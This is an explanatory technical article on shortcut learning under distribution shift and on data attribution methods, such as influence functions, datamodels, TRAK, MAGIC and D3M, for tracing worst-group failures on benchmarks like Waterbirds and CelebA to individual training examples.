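# Tracing shortcut failures under distribution shift to training examples

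## Shortcuts, groups and worst-group accuracy

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on a model's training data but fails on other data. The standard example is a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds by the background. In a more serious example, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, describe networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital. Such a network can score well on scans from the hospitals in its training data, so its average accuracy on those scans may not reveal the shortcut.

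A core feature is an input feature that determines the label and continues to do so when the data change, such as the shape of the bird. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but need not be correlated with it elsewhere, such as the water behind the bird. A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a spurious feature. Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on. A shortcut fails when such a shift breaks the correlation between the spurious feature and the label.

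Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study this failure in a controlled setting. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background.

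A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, here the background, which gives four groups. The group sizes below come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023), and the accuracies come from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

| Group | Training images | Test images | Test accuracy, standard training |
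|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,225 | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,225 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | 72.6% |

The shortcut gives the right label in the first two groups, called majority groups, and the wrong label in the other two, called minority groups. A training example from a minority group is a counterexample to the shortcut, and Waterbirds has 240 of them.

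Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Every image counts equally here, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the weight. A rule that used only the background would correctly label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%).

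The average accuracy in Liu and colleagues' experiment was 97.3%. (Papers on Waterbirds usually weight the test groups by their share of the training set, since the test set itself has as many birds on the wrong background as on the right one.) Had the model misclassified every single waterbird on land, that average would have dropped by less than one point. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model f serves worst:

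$$\min_{g}\ \Pr\big(f(x)=y \mid g\big)$$

Worst-group accuracy is particularly suited to subpopulation shift, in which the groups stay the same but their proportions change. Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below that of the worst group. This bound does not cover images outside the four groups, such as a waterbird in a car park.

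Three other benchmarks share this structure, and unlike Waterbirds they consist of photographs and texts that nobody composed for the purpose.

- CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits, 162,770 of them for training. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious feature is gender: the training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, also use the portraits for a second task, CelebA-Age, in which the label is young or old and gender is again the spurious feature.
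- MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never" or "nothing", a trace of how crowd workers wrote them, and only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs combine such a word with a second sentence that does follow.
- CivilComments holds online comments with the labels toxic and non-toxic. The spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion or a gender. Some papers divide the comments into four groups and others into sixteen overlapping ones, which makes their scores incomparable from the start.

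In Liu and colleagues' experiments, standard training reached an average accuracy of 95.6% on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy was 47.2%. The corresponding figures were 82.4% and 67.9% on MultiNLI, and 92.6% and 57.4% on CivilComments.

The worst-group accuracy of standard training varies widely, even on the same dataset. On Waterbirds, it is 57.9% in Jain and colleagues' paper and 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues'. Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced the dataset, obtained 6.7% after a single pass over the data, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, 60.0% with default settings and 63.7% after a search over settings. Average accuracy stayed between 93.8% and 97.3% across these runs. Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on when training stops and which validation score is used to choose the settings, so comparisons are meaningful only within one paper.

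### Why a network takes the shortcut

It is puzzling that models rely on the background, because it predicts the label less accurately than the bird does. In the Waterbirds training set, the background matches the label in 95% of images, while the bird matches it in all of them apart from a few known labelling errors.

Networks rely on shortcuts partly because of simplicity bias, the tendency to fit simple functions before complex ones and sometimes instead of them. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated a demonstration of this that Shah and colleagues devised in 2020. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to classify, such as a car or a truck. When both halves predicted the label perfectly in training, the network relied on the digit alone and scored 0% on the worst group of test images, where the halves disagreed. When the digit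 predicted the wrong label in 1% or 5% of the training images, the network also learned the harder half.

Recent work gives this bias a mechanism. The neural tangent kernel is a matrix that records, for each pair of examples, how far a training step on one of them moves the network's output on the other. In very wide networks the matrix stays constant during training, and the error along its i-th eigenvector then shrinks as

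$$e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$$

where λᵢ is the eigenvalue, η the learning rate and t the training time. The network therefore learns directions with large eigenvalues first. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, worked this out for linear networks on data that fall into clusters. Directions that point towards large clusters have large eigenvalues, and in a dataset like Waterbirds the large clusters are the majority groups.

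One might hope that longer training evens this out. It does not. For clusters whose centres lie at right angles to each other, Lim and colleagues derive the weight that the trained network gives to the direction of cluster k, up to a sign for the class:

$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{V + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

Here πₖ is the cluster's share of the data, μₖ is its centre and V is the average variance within clusters. If V were zero, the share would cancel out and cluster size would make no difference. Real images scatter widely around their cluster centres, so the larger cluster keeps the larger weight. The proofs cover only linear networks, but measurements on ResNet-18, a common image network, agree with them. The shortcut features predicted the label less well than the core features but aligned more closely with the top eigenvectors.

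*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the best rule is the one that minimizes its own length plus the length of the corrections it needs. A short rule with exceptions is therefore preferred as long as the list of exceptions is short. On this account, a network moves from the shortcut to the core feature only once there is enough data that the longer rule saves more in corrections than it adds in length. Networks followed this path in the paper's semi-synthetic benchmark.

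A modern network is also large enough to memorise the training examples that contradict the shortcut. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained with default settings classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but its test accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%.

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) gave the explanation that most later work builds on. In its model, each example has a core feature, a spurious feature and many noise dimensions specific to that example. A network memorises an example by putting weight on its noise dimensions. It can reach zero training error in two ways. It can use the spurious feature and memorise the counterexamples, in which case the squared size of the weights grows with the number of counterexamples. Or it can use the core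 feature and memorise every example on which that feature is too noisy, in which case the squared size of the weights grows with the size of the whole training set. This kind of training ends at the solution with the smallest weights, so it ends at the shortcut when counterexamples are rare.

The argument assumes that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one and that both are equally easy to learn, so it does not directly cover a core feature that predicts better but is harder to extract. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) helps with this case because its spurious feature is easier to learn. Without example-specific noise, standard training began with the spurious feature and then shifted to the core feature, because the counterexamples were still producing errors. With such noise, the network memorised the counterexamples, which removed the errors that would have pushed it towards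 the core feature.

Memorisation matters for tracing failures to data because, in the 2020 model, the weight on one example's noise changes the prediction for that example and practically no other. A memorised training example of a waterbird on land therefore does little to improve predictions for new waterbirds on land.

A network that relies on the background can still learn what a waterbird looks like. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on a version of Waterbirds and tested them on birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, and even for a network that had seen no counterexamples, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. These networks had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which surely helped. These results suggest that the core feature is present inside the network, but the final layer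 gives it too little weight. However, *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) finds that the shortcut is spread over the whole network, with shallow layers mostly encoding the spurious feature and deeper layers mostly losing the core one.

### The usual remedies

Four remedies serve as yardsticks in this field.

- Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss on the worst group, by giving more weight during training to groups with high loss.
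- Balancing makes all groups count equally, either by drawing from each equally often or by discarding examples until every group is as small as the smallest, which on Waterbirds leaves 224 images.
- Just Train Twice trains a first model briefly and then a second one on data in which the first model's mistakes appear many times over.
- DFR (deep feature reweighting) keeps a network from standard training and refits only its last layer on a small set with balanced groups.

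Their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds show again how much depends on who ran the experiment:

| Method | Group labels required | Kirichenko and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 74.9% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | validation set | 86.7% | 63.6% |
| Balancing by discarding | training and validation sets | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| Group DRO | training and validation sets | 91.4% | 72.5% |
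| DFR | validation set | 92.9% | 89.0% |

The first column's figures for Just Train Twice and Group DRO match those in the papers that introduced the methods, so even a single table can mix results from different experiments. Comparing the 86.7% for Just Train Twice with the 57.9% for standard training would suggest a gain of 29 points, but the gain in Jain and colleagues' own runs was under six.

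All four remedies need labels for which group each example belongs to, at least for a validation set, so somebody must already suspect the background. Just Train Twice finds its examples without group labels but still relies on them to choose its settings. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5% when Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead. The particular examples it picks don't seem to matter much, since replacing each with a random example from the same group lowered accuracy by less than one point.

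That last result is a problem for anyone who hopes to trace a failure to individual training examples. Data attribution aims to do this by estimating how a model's behaviour would change if one removed or reweighted given examples. A list of the images that taught a network to rely on water would tell its developers which ones to inspect or delete, perhaps without having to guess the shortcut first. For the list to be useful, there must be a clear definition of what makes a training example "responsible" and a way to measure a group's failure. The listed examples must also cause the failure and be few enough to act on, and the failure must be detectable in advance. The same problem is harder for agents that learn a proxy goal, one that coincided with the rewarded goal during training. Can data attribution identify the training examples behind a shortcut failure before anyone deploys the model?

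## What it means for a training example to be responsible for a failure

Research on data attribution mostly defines responsibility by a counterfactual. A training example is responsible for a failure to the extent that the model would have failed less if it had trained without that example. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, to estimate this effect in modern machine learning models.

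To state the definition exactly, let f(S) be the value of the target after training on the dataset S. The target is whatever measured behaviour one wants to explain, such as the average margin on waterbirds on land. (A margin is a number that is positive when the model favours the correct label and grows with its confidence.) Removing example i and retraining changes the target by

$$\Delta_i = f(S \setminus \{i\}) - f(S)$$

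If Δᵢ is positive, the model does better without the example, so the example bears some responsibility for the failure. If Δᵢ is negative, the example was reducing the failure. Attribution methods usually use the opposite sign, reporting how much the example adds to the target.

A network's initial weights and the order of its training examples are random, so two runs on the same data produce different networks, and Δᵢ can differ between them. Most methods therefore estimate the average of Δᵢ over many runs. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead holds all random choices fixed and estimates Δᵢ for one particular network. A developer who wants to know why a finished network fails needs the value for that network, whereas someone who plans to clean the data and train again needs the average.

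Responsibility has rival definitions. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages an example's effect over all the subsets of the data that it could join. Computing it takes 2ⁿ retrainings for n examples, according to *Bergson* (2026), which introduces a software library for data attribution. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score training examples by how much more uncertain the model becomes about an input without them. Their score agrees with the influence function, derived below, for a single example, so the choice between the two matters mainly for sets of examples.

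### Thirteen examples

The definition is easiest to see on a dataset small enough to refit by hand. Each example has a core feature c and a spurious feature s. A value of 1 means that the feature points to the correct label, −1 that it points to the wrong one, and 0 that it carries no information. The model's margin on an example is a weighted sum of the two features, and training chooses the weights that bring all margins as close as possible to 1:

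$$\min_{w_c,\,w_s} \sum_{i=1}^{13} \left(1 - w_c c_i - w_s s_i\right)^2$$

Twelve examples belong to the majority group. In six of them, the easy ones, both features point to the correct label, like a clearly visible waterbird on water. In the six hard ones the core feature is 0, as if the bird were too blurred to recognise. The thirteenth is a counterexample, like a waterbird on land. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

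$$7w_c + 5w_s = 7, \qquad 5w_c + 13w_s = 11$$

The solution is 6/11 for the core weight and 7/11 for the spurious weight. The model therefore leans more on the spurious feature, and its margin on the counterexample is 6/11 − 7/11 = −0.091, a misclassification. Any new waterbird on land with the same features gets the same margin, so this number can serve as the target. Deleting one example at a time and refitting gives its change:

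| Deleted example | Features (c, s) | Margin before deletion | Change in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of six easy majority examples | (1, 1) | 1.182 | +0.019 |
| One of six hard majority examples | (0, 1) | 0.636 | +0.074 |
| The counterexample | (1, −1) | −0.091 | −0.909 |

Easy and hard majority examples have the same label and spurious feature, but a hard example does almost four times as much damage as an easy one. The model can improve its fit to a hard example only by raising the spurious weight. Deleting a hard example lowers that weight by 0.043 and raises the core weight by 0.031.

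Easy examples do less damage, and for a different reason. The model's outputs on them exceed the target of 1, and squared loss penalises the excess, so each one lowers the core weight more than the spurious weight. Common classification losses do not penalise a high margin, so with them an easy example might well help.

No single deletion repairs the failure. Removing one of the hard examples still leaves the target at −0.017. Without the counterexample, the model fits the remaining twelve examples perfectly using the spurious feature alone, and the target falls to −1.

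### Resemblance, shared features and difficulty

Similarity to the failing input can be a misleading guide to which training examples are responsible for the failure. In the small dataset, searching by similarity would return the counterexample, whose removal makes the failure much worse. Koh and Liang found a similar problem in a model that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Many of the 7s in the training set made the model worse at recognising a test image of a 7, although all of them counted as helpful when judged by pixel similarity. In another experiment, some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish were photographs of dogs.

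Carrying the spurious feature also isn't enough to make an example responsible. All twelve majority examples above carry it to the same degree, but their effects differ. Koh and Liang built a more realistic case using the records of 20,000 diabetic patients and a model that predicted readmission to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, so three of the remaining four children were readmissions. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

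For one such child, picked at random, the four children in the training set were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who had returned contributed to the model's error, while the one who had not returned counteracted it. This was hard to see from the model's weights, since 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the spurious feature of being a child.

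An example's difficulty is separate from its responsibility for a failure. The counterexample has the largest training error of the thirteen examples, but it is the last one that should be deleted. Difficulty and influence also differed when Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam dataset and simulated a person checking for mistakes. The simulated checker found the flipped labels faster by checking emails in order of their estimated influence on their own predictions than by checking them in order of training error.

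### The influence function

Retraining once for every example is out of the question for a large dataset. An influence function replaces it with a derivative, which tells how the target responds when one example's weight changes slightly. The derivation starts from parameters θ̂ that minimise the average training loss R(θ). Give example i a small extra weight ε, so that training now minimises R(θ) + εℓᵢ(θ). At the new minimum, which one can call θ̂(ε), the gradient is zero:

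$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Now expand this around the old minimum, where the gradient of R is zero, and keep only the terms that are linear in ε. With H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, this leaves

$$H(\hat\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta) + \varepsilon \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta) \approx 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

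Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing it corresponds to ε = −1/n. The chain rule then turns the change in the parameters into a change in the target:

$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

Here f is the target as a function of the parameters. The gradient on the right is large if the model fits example i badly, and the gradient on the left gives the direction to move the parameters to raise the target. The inverse Hessian between them accounts for the rest of the training data by giving less weight to directions that would quickly raise the loss on other examples.

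The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neural networks satisfy neither condition. Koh and Liang worked around this by adding a constant to the diagonal of H. On a network for handwritten digits, the estimated and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86, but the test was lenient because the network had only 2,616 parameters and each retraining continued from the existing weights.

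Even where all assumptions hold, the estimate can be far off. The thirteen-example dataset satisfies them, and these are its influence estimates:

| Deleted example | True change | Influence estimate | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy majority example | +0.019 | +0.017 | 0.15 |
| Hard majority example | +0.074 | +0.066 | 0.11 |
| Counterexample | −0.909 | −0.496 | 0.45 |

The estimates have the right signs and the right order, but the one for the counterexample captures little more than half of its effect. The reason is that deleting an example also deletes its contribution to the Hessian, which the influence function holds fixed. For least squares, the error has an exact form:

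$$\Delta_i = \frac{\text{influence estimate}}{1 - h_i}, \qquad h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$$

Each row of the matrix X holds one example's features, and the leverage hᵢ measures how much the model's fit at example i depends on that example alone. The leverages add up to the number of fitted weights, which is two here. A counterexample is rare by definition, and few other examples pull the weights in the same direction, so it has both a large effect and a high leverage. The estimate is therefore least accurate for the examples with the largest effects.

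*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes a correction for this. In logistic regression and related models, the correction divides each estimate by 1 − hᵢ. On five classification tasks with images, emails and sounds, ordinary influence functions typically understated the effect of deletions, while the rescaled version came close to the actual effect. Rubinstein and Hopkins also added a mislabelled photograph, such as a car labelled "truck", to the training data. Ordinary influence functions again underestimated how much removing it would change the prediction for that same photograph.

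The gap between ordinary influence estimates and true effects widens as the number of parameters grows relative to the number of examples. In a linear model with enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, the training errors are practically zero, and so are the influence estimates, whatever the true effects are. This matters for shortcuts because large networks tend to memorise the training examples that contradict a shortcut.

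### Linear datamodels

Instead of deriving the effect of each example, one can learn it from many retrained models. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained networks on random subsets of a dataset and then fitted a simple function that predicts a network's output from the list of examples in its subset. The function is linear, with one coefficient βᵢ per training example:

$$g(S') = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} \beta_i$$

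The pixels of the training images do not enter into it at all. For each test image, Ilyas and colleagues chose the coefficients that best predicted the margins of m trained networks, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero:

$$\min_\beta\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(g(S_j) - f(S_j)\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

They did this for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, using 300,000 networks that each trained on a random half of the data. On new random halves, the margins predicted by a plain sum had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, averaged over 100 networks per subset. That figure slightly overstates the method's accuracy because it pools many test images, some of which have higher margins than others regardless of the subset. But the predicted and actual margins were also correlated when each image was considered separately.

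This success depends on the penalty. Coefficients fitted to all 300,000 networks without a penalty predicted worse than those fitted to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen one.

A datamodel coefficient estimates the average effect of adding an example to a random half of the training data, whereas an influence function estimates the effect of slightly changing the example's weight when all the data is present. The two may differ for rare examples. A random half of the Waterbirds training set has about 28 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and adding one more may have a larger effect there than in the full set.

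The training images with the largest coefficients, positive or negative, tended to look like the test image. Responsible examples therefore often resemble the test image, but the sign of the coefficient still has to be estimated from the retrained networks. Datamodels also did better than influence functions or similarity at finding small sets of training images that a prediction depended on. However, they require training a very large number of networks. Ilyas and colleagues could train 40,000 small networks a day on a machine with eight graphics processors, so 300,000 took about a week, but nobody can train that many large language models.

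### TRAK, step by step

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) designed *TRAK* to match datamodels with only a handful of trained networks. The method turns the network into a logistic regression, for which a good formula for the effect of removing a training example has existed since 1981. For a classifier with two labels, the method works as follows.

1. **Linearise the network.** Close to the final parameters θ*, the network's output on an example z is roughly linear in the parameters: f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*)ᵀ(θ − θ*). Training this approximation is a logistic regression in which the gradient ∇f(z; θ*) takes the place of the input features.
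2. **Shrink the gradients.** A gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters, often millions. TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix P to get a much shorter vector φ(z) = Pᵀ∇f(z; θ*). Random projections of this kind roughly preserve the inner products between vectors, and the scores depend on little else.
3. **Compute the scores.** Let Φ be the matrix of shortened gradients for all training examples, and pᵢ the probability that the network gives to the correct label of example i. The score of example i for the output on z is

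$$\tau_i = \phi(z)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi(z_i)\,(1 - p_i)$$

4. **Average over networks.** TRAK repeats these steps for several networks, each trained on a different random subset. It averages the error terms 1 − pᵢ and the rest of the formula separately and then multiplies the averages. This reduces the role of chance in any one run.
5. **Remove small scores.** Most training examples hardly affect a given prediction, so TRAK shrinks all scores towards zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero.

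The formula in the third step has the same structure as the influence function, with an error term for the training example, a gradient for the target and an inverse matrix between them. The classical formula for logistic regression also divides by 1 minus the leverage. Park and colleagues left out this division because it had little effect on their results. But they averaged over ordinary test examples, and the thirteen-example dataset suggests that leaving it out could matter for a rare counterexample.

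Park and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on short texts and looked for the texts that had taught it particular facts. TRAK was worse than a keyword search at finding texts that state those facts. But when they deleted the texts with the highest TRAK scores and trained again, accuracy on the facts fell by 34%. Deleting the texts that state the facts lowered it by less than half as much. The texts that support a fact can therefore differ from the texts that caused the model to learn it, and only retraining shows which texts are the causes.

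### Checking scores against retrained models

The usual measure of an attribution method's accuracy is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced together with TRAK. To compute it, one draws random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training data, trains a network on each and records the target. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman correlation ρ between predictions and outcomes, which compares only their rankings:

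$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big(f(S_1), \dots, f(S_m)\big),\ \big(\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_1}\tau_i,\ \dots,\ \sum_{i\in S_m}\tau_i\big)\Big)$$

A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Researchers usually average the LDS over many test examples. On image and language tasks, TRAK reached about the same LDS as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation, while older influence-function methods and similarity measures scored much lower.

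Low scores are partly an effect of noise. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compare two sources of variation in a network's output: which half of the data it trained on, and the random choices made during training. Write λ for the ratio of the random variance to the variance due to the data. If one averages R training runs per subset, the measured correlation shrinks to

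$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

On CIFAR-10, λ was about 3.4, so a perfect method would get a correlation of roughly 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with the five runs that Park and colleagues used. On two language tasks, λ was only 0.2 and 0.4, so noise cannot explain much of a low score there. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it.

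For large models, even a few hundred retrainings are too many. One substitute is to train the finished model for one more step on the examples a method ranks highest and measure how much the target improves. *LoRIF* (2026) reports that this test agreed closely with the LDS across attribution methods, except for one based on similarity between the model's internal representations. The test may therefore be least reliable for distinguishing examples responsible for a failure from those that only resemble it.

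### MAGIC and the exact influence function

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the influence function without the approximations that earlier methods needed for neural networks. It treats the training run as a single calculation from the examples' weights to the target, and differentiates it by going through the training steps in reverse order. At each step, it computes how much every example in the batch affected the target through that update, and it adds up these contributions over the whole run.

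In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC again in their own experiments. The table shows both groups' results alongside one for EK-FAC, an influence-function method that approximates the Hessian.

| Method | Model and data | Share of data removed | LDS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | Image network, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.25 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
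| MAGIC | Image network, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.96 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| MAGIC | Image network, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.91 | Chen and colleagues |
| MAGIC | Image network, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.78 | Chen and colleagues |
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B, instruction data | 1% | 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| MAGIC | Small language model, children's stories | 5% | 0.996 | Chen and colleagues |
| EK-FAC, average of ten models | GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 50% | 0.46 | Vary and colleagues |

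The rows are not strictly comparable. MAGIC predicts how one network with fixed random choices would change, and the experiments test that prediction. TRAK and EK-FAC, the earlier methods in the first row, are designed to predict the average over many runs, so part of their low score comes from variation between individual runs. Still, the gap is very large, and on Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

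MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it must be rerun for every target. For a single CIFAR-10 image it took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, far less than TRAK or EK-FAC, but for thousands of images it would be the slowest of the three. Chen and colleagues point out that one backward pass can handle any weighted sum of targets. This suits shortcut failures because the average margin on a group is such a sum, and so takes no more computation than a single image.

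Their attempts to handle many separate images with few passes were less accurate. With 100 passes for 500 CIFAR-10 images, the better of their two methods by LDS reached 0.45. The other reached only 0.34 but reproduced the table of influences much more faithfully, with a relative error of 0.16 against 0.78. The LDS gives every test image equal weight, while the relative error depends mostly on images with large influences. Badly misclassified images tend to have large influences, because the gradient of the loss grows with the error, so the method with the lower LDS could be better for studying failures.

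MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not cause an erratic change in the result. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first and treating the resulting model as the starting point often fixes this, but MAGIC then does not measure the data's effect during those steps. That omission may be serious for shortcut failures, because networks tend to pick up shortcuts early in training.

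The exact influence function is still only a derivative. The formula above is already exact for the thirteen-example dataset, yet it gives −0.496 for the counterexample, whose true effect is −0.909. Ilyas and Engstrom also saw MAGIC's accuracy decline as they removed more data. In addition, the LDS tests only sums of individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) explains that two training processes can have identical individual scores and still respond differently when particular examples are removed together.

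A high LDS is therefore limited evidence that a method is accurate for a small minority group. Deleting a random 1% of the Waterbirds training set removes 48 images, and more than half of such deletions would include none of the 56 waterbirds on land. A method could be wrong about the effect of all 56 and still rank most of these deletions correctly.

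## Scoring training examples by their effect on the worst-performing group

Attribution methods explain one number at a time, so tracing a shortcut failure to training data starts with choosing a number to summarize a pattern across many images. Gradient-based methods cannot directly use accuracy on the failing group, the obvious choice, because its derivative is almost always zero. A tiny change to the parameters doesn't change accuracy unless some image lies right at the decision boundary. The average margin on the group changes smoothly, so it is a convenient substitute.

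### From single images to groups

Let τᵢ(z) be the score of training example i for the margin on validation image z. A positive score means that the example raises the margin. The score for a whole group g is the average over V_g, the validation images in that group:

$$\tau_i(g) = \frac{1}{|V_g|}\sum_{z \in V_g} \tau_i(z)$$

Averaging scores over a group adds no further error, because a linear datamodel predicts each margin as a sum of scores. The group's average predicted margin is therefore the sum of the averaged scores. Only the validation images need group labels, because every training example receives a score regardless of its group.

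The average margin is still an imperfect proxy for accuracy, because it can rise when the model becomes more confident about the waterbirds on land it already classified correctly but still misclassifies the rest.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on several groups. A score based only on waterbirds on land would leave out landbirds on water, on which models trained the standard way are almost as inaccurate. A repair that targets only one of these groups could make the other the worst-performing group.

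Jain and colleagues deal with this in their method D3M (data debiasing with datamodels) by giving each group a weight that grows with its loss. The alignment score of training example i is

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\beta \ell_g}\, \tau_i(g)}{\sum_{g'} e^{\beta \ell_{g'}}}$$

where ℓ_g is the loss of an ordinary model on the validation images in group g. The temperature β controls how strongly the score favours groups with high loss. At β = 0 all groups count equally, and as β grows, the score approaches the score for the worst group alone.

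Suppose the losses are 0.05 and 0.1 on the majority groups and 1.0 and 1.2 on the minority groups. With β = 1, the majority groups get about 13% of the weight each, and the minority groups get 33% and 41%. With β = 10, the worst group gets 88% and the other minority group gets nearly all the rest. Jain and colleagues set β to 1 and did not tune it. At that setting, the majority groups keep enough weight to count against deleting examples that the model needs to perform well on them.

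### D3M: deleting the examples with negative scores

D3M then repairs the dataset in four steps:

1. Train 100 networks, each on a random half of the training data, and use TRAK to score every training example for every validation example.
2. Average the scores within each group and combine them into alignment scores.
3. Delete all training examples whose alignment score is negative.
4. Train a new network on the remaining data in the standard way.

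The first step takes most of the compute. Training one hundred networks is manageable for the small ResNet-18 in these experiments, but not for a large language model. Jain and colleagues point out that any other method of estimating datamodel scores could replace TRAK.

The third step is risky because each score describes the effect of deleting one example from an otherwise complete dataset, whereas the rule deletes all the examples with negative scores together. In the thirteen-example dataset from the discussion of influence functions, all twelve majority examples have negative alignment scores if the validation set contains the same kinds of example. Deleting two of the six hard ones repairs the failure by raising the margin on the counterexample from −0.091 to +0.077. Deleting all twelve leaves only the counterexample, and the smallest weights that fit it are 1/2 for the core feature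 and −1/2 for the spurious one. That model would treat a water background as evidence against a waterbird and misclassify every blurred waterbird on water.

A safer way to choose the number of deletions is to try several and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. On CelebA-Age, the task of telling young faces from old ones, the simple rule deleted only slightly more examples than this search would have. Jain and colleagues therefore used the rule for their main results, which give worst-group accuracy in per cent:

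| Method | Group labels required | CelebA-Age | CelebA (hair colour) | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Just Train Twice | validation set | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| DFR | validation set | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
| D3M | validation set | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Balancing by sampling | training and validation sets | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
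| Balancing by discarding | training and validation sets | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Group DRO | training and validation sets | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

Among the methods that need group labels only for validation, D3M did best on every dataset except Waterbirds. Its lead on MultiNLI is small, and a more detailed table in the same paper lists its score there as 75.5% instead of 76.0%. D3M was also competitive with methods that use the group label of every training example. It beat Group DRO by almost 15 points on Waterbirds, but this is weak evidence because Group DRO reached 91.4% on that dataset in experiments by other researchers.

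DFR had an advantage on Waterbirds that has little to do with the quality of either method. It refits the last layer of the network on the validation images, which include 133 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. D3M uses those 133 images only to compute scores, so its final network never trains on them.

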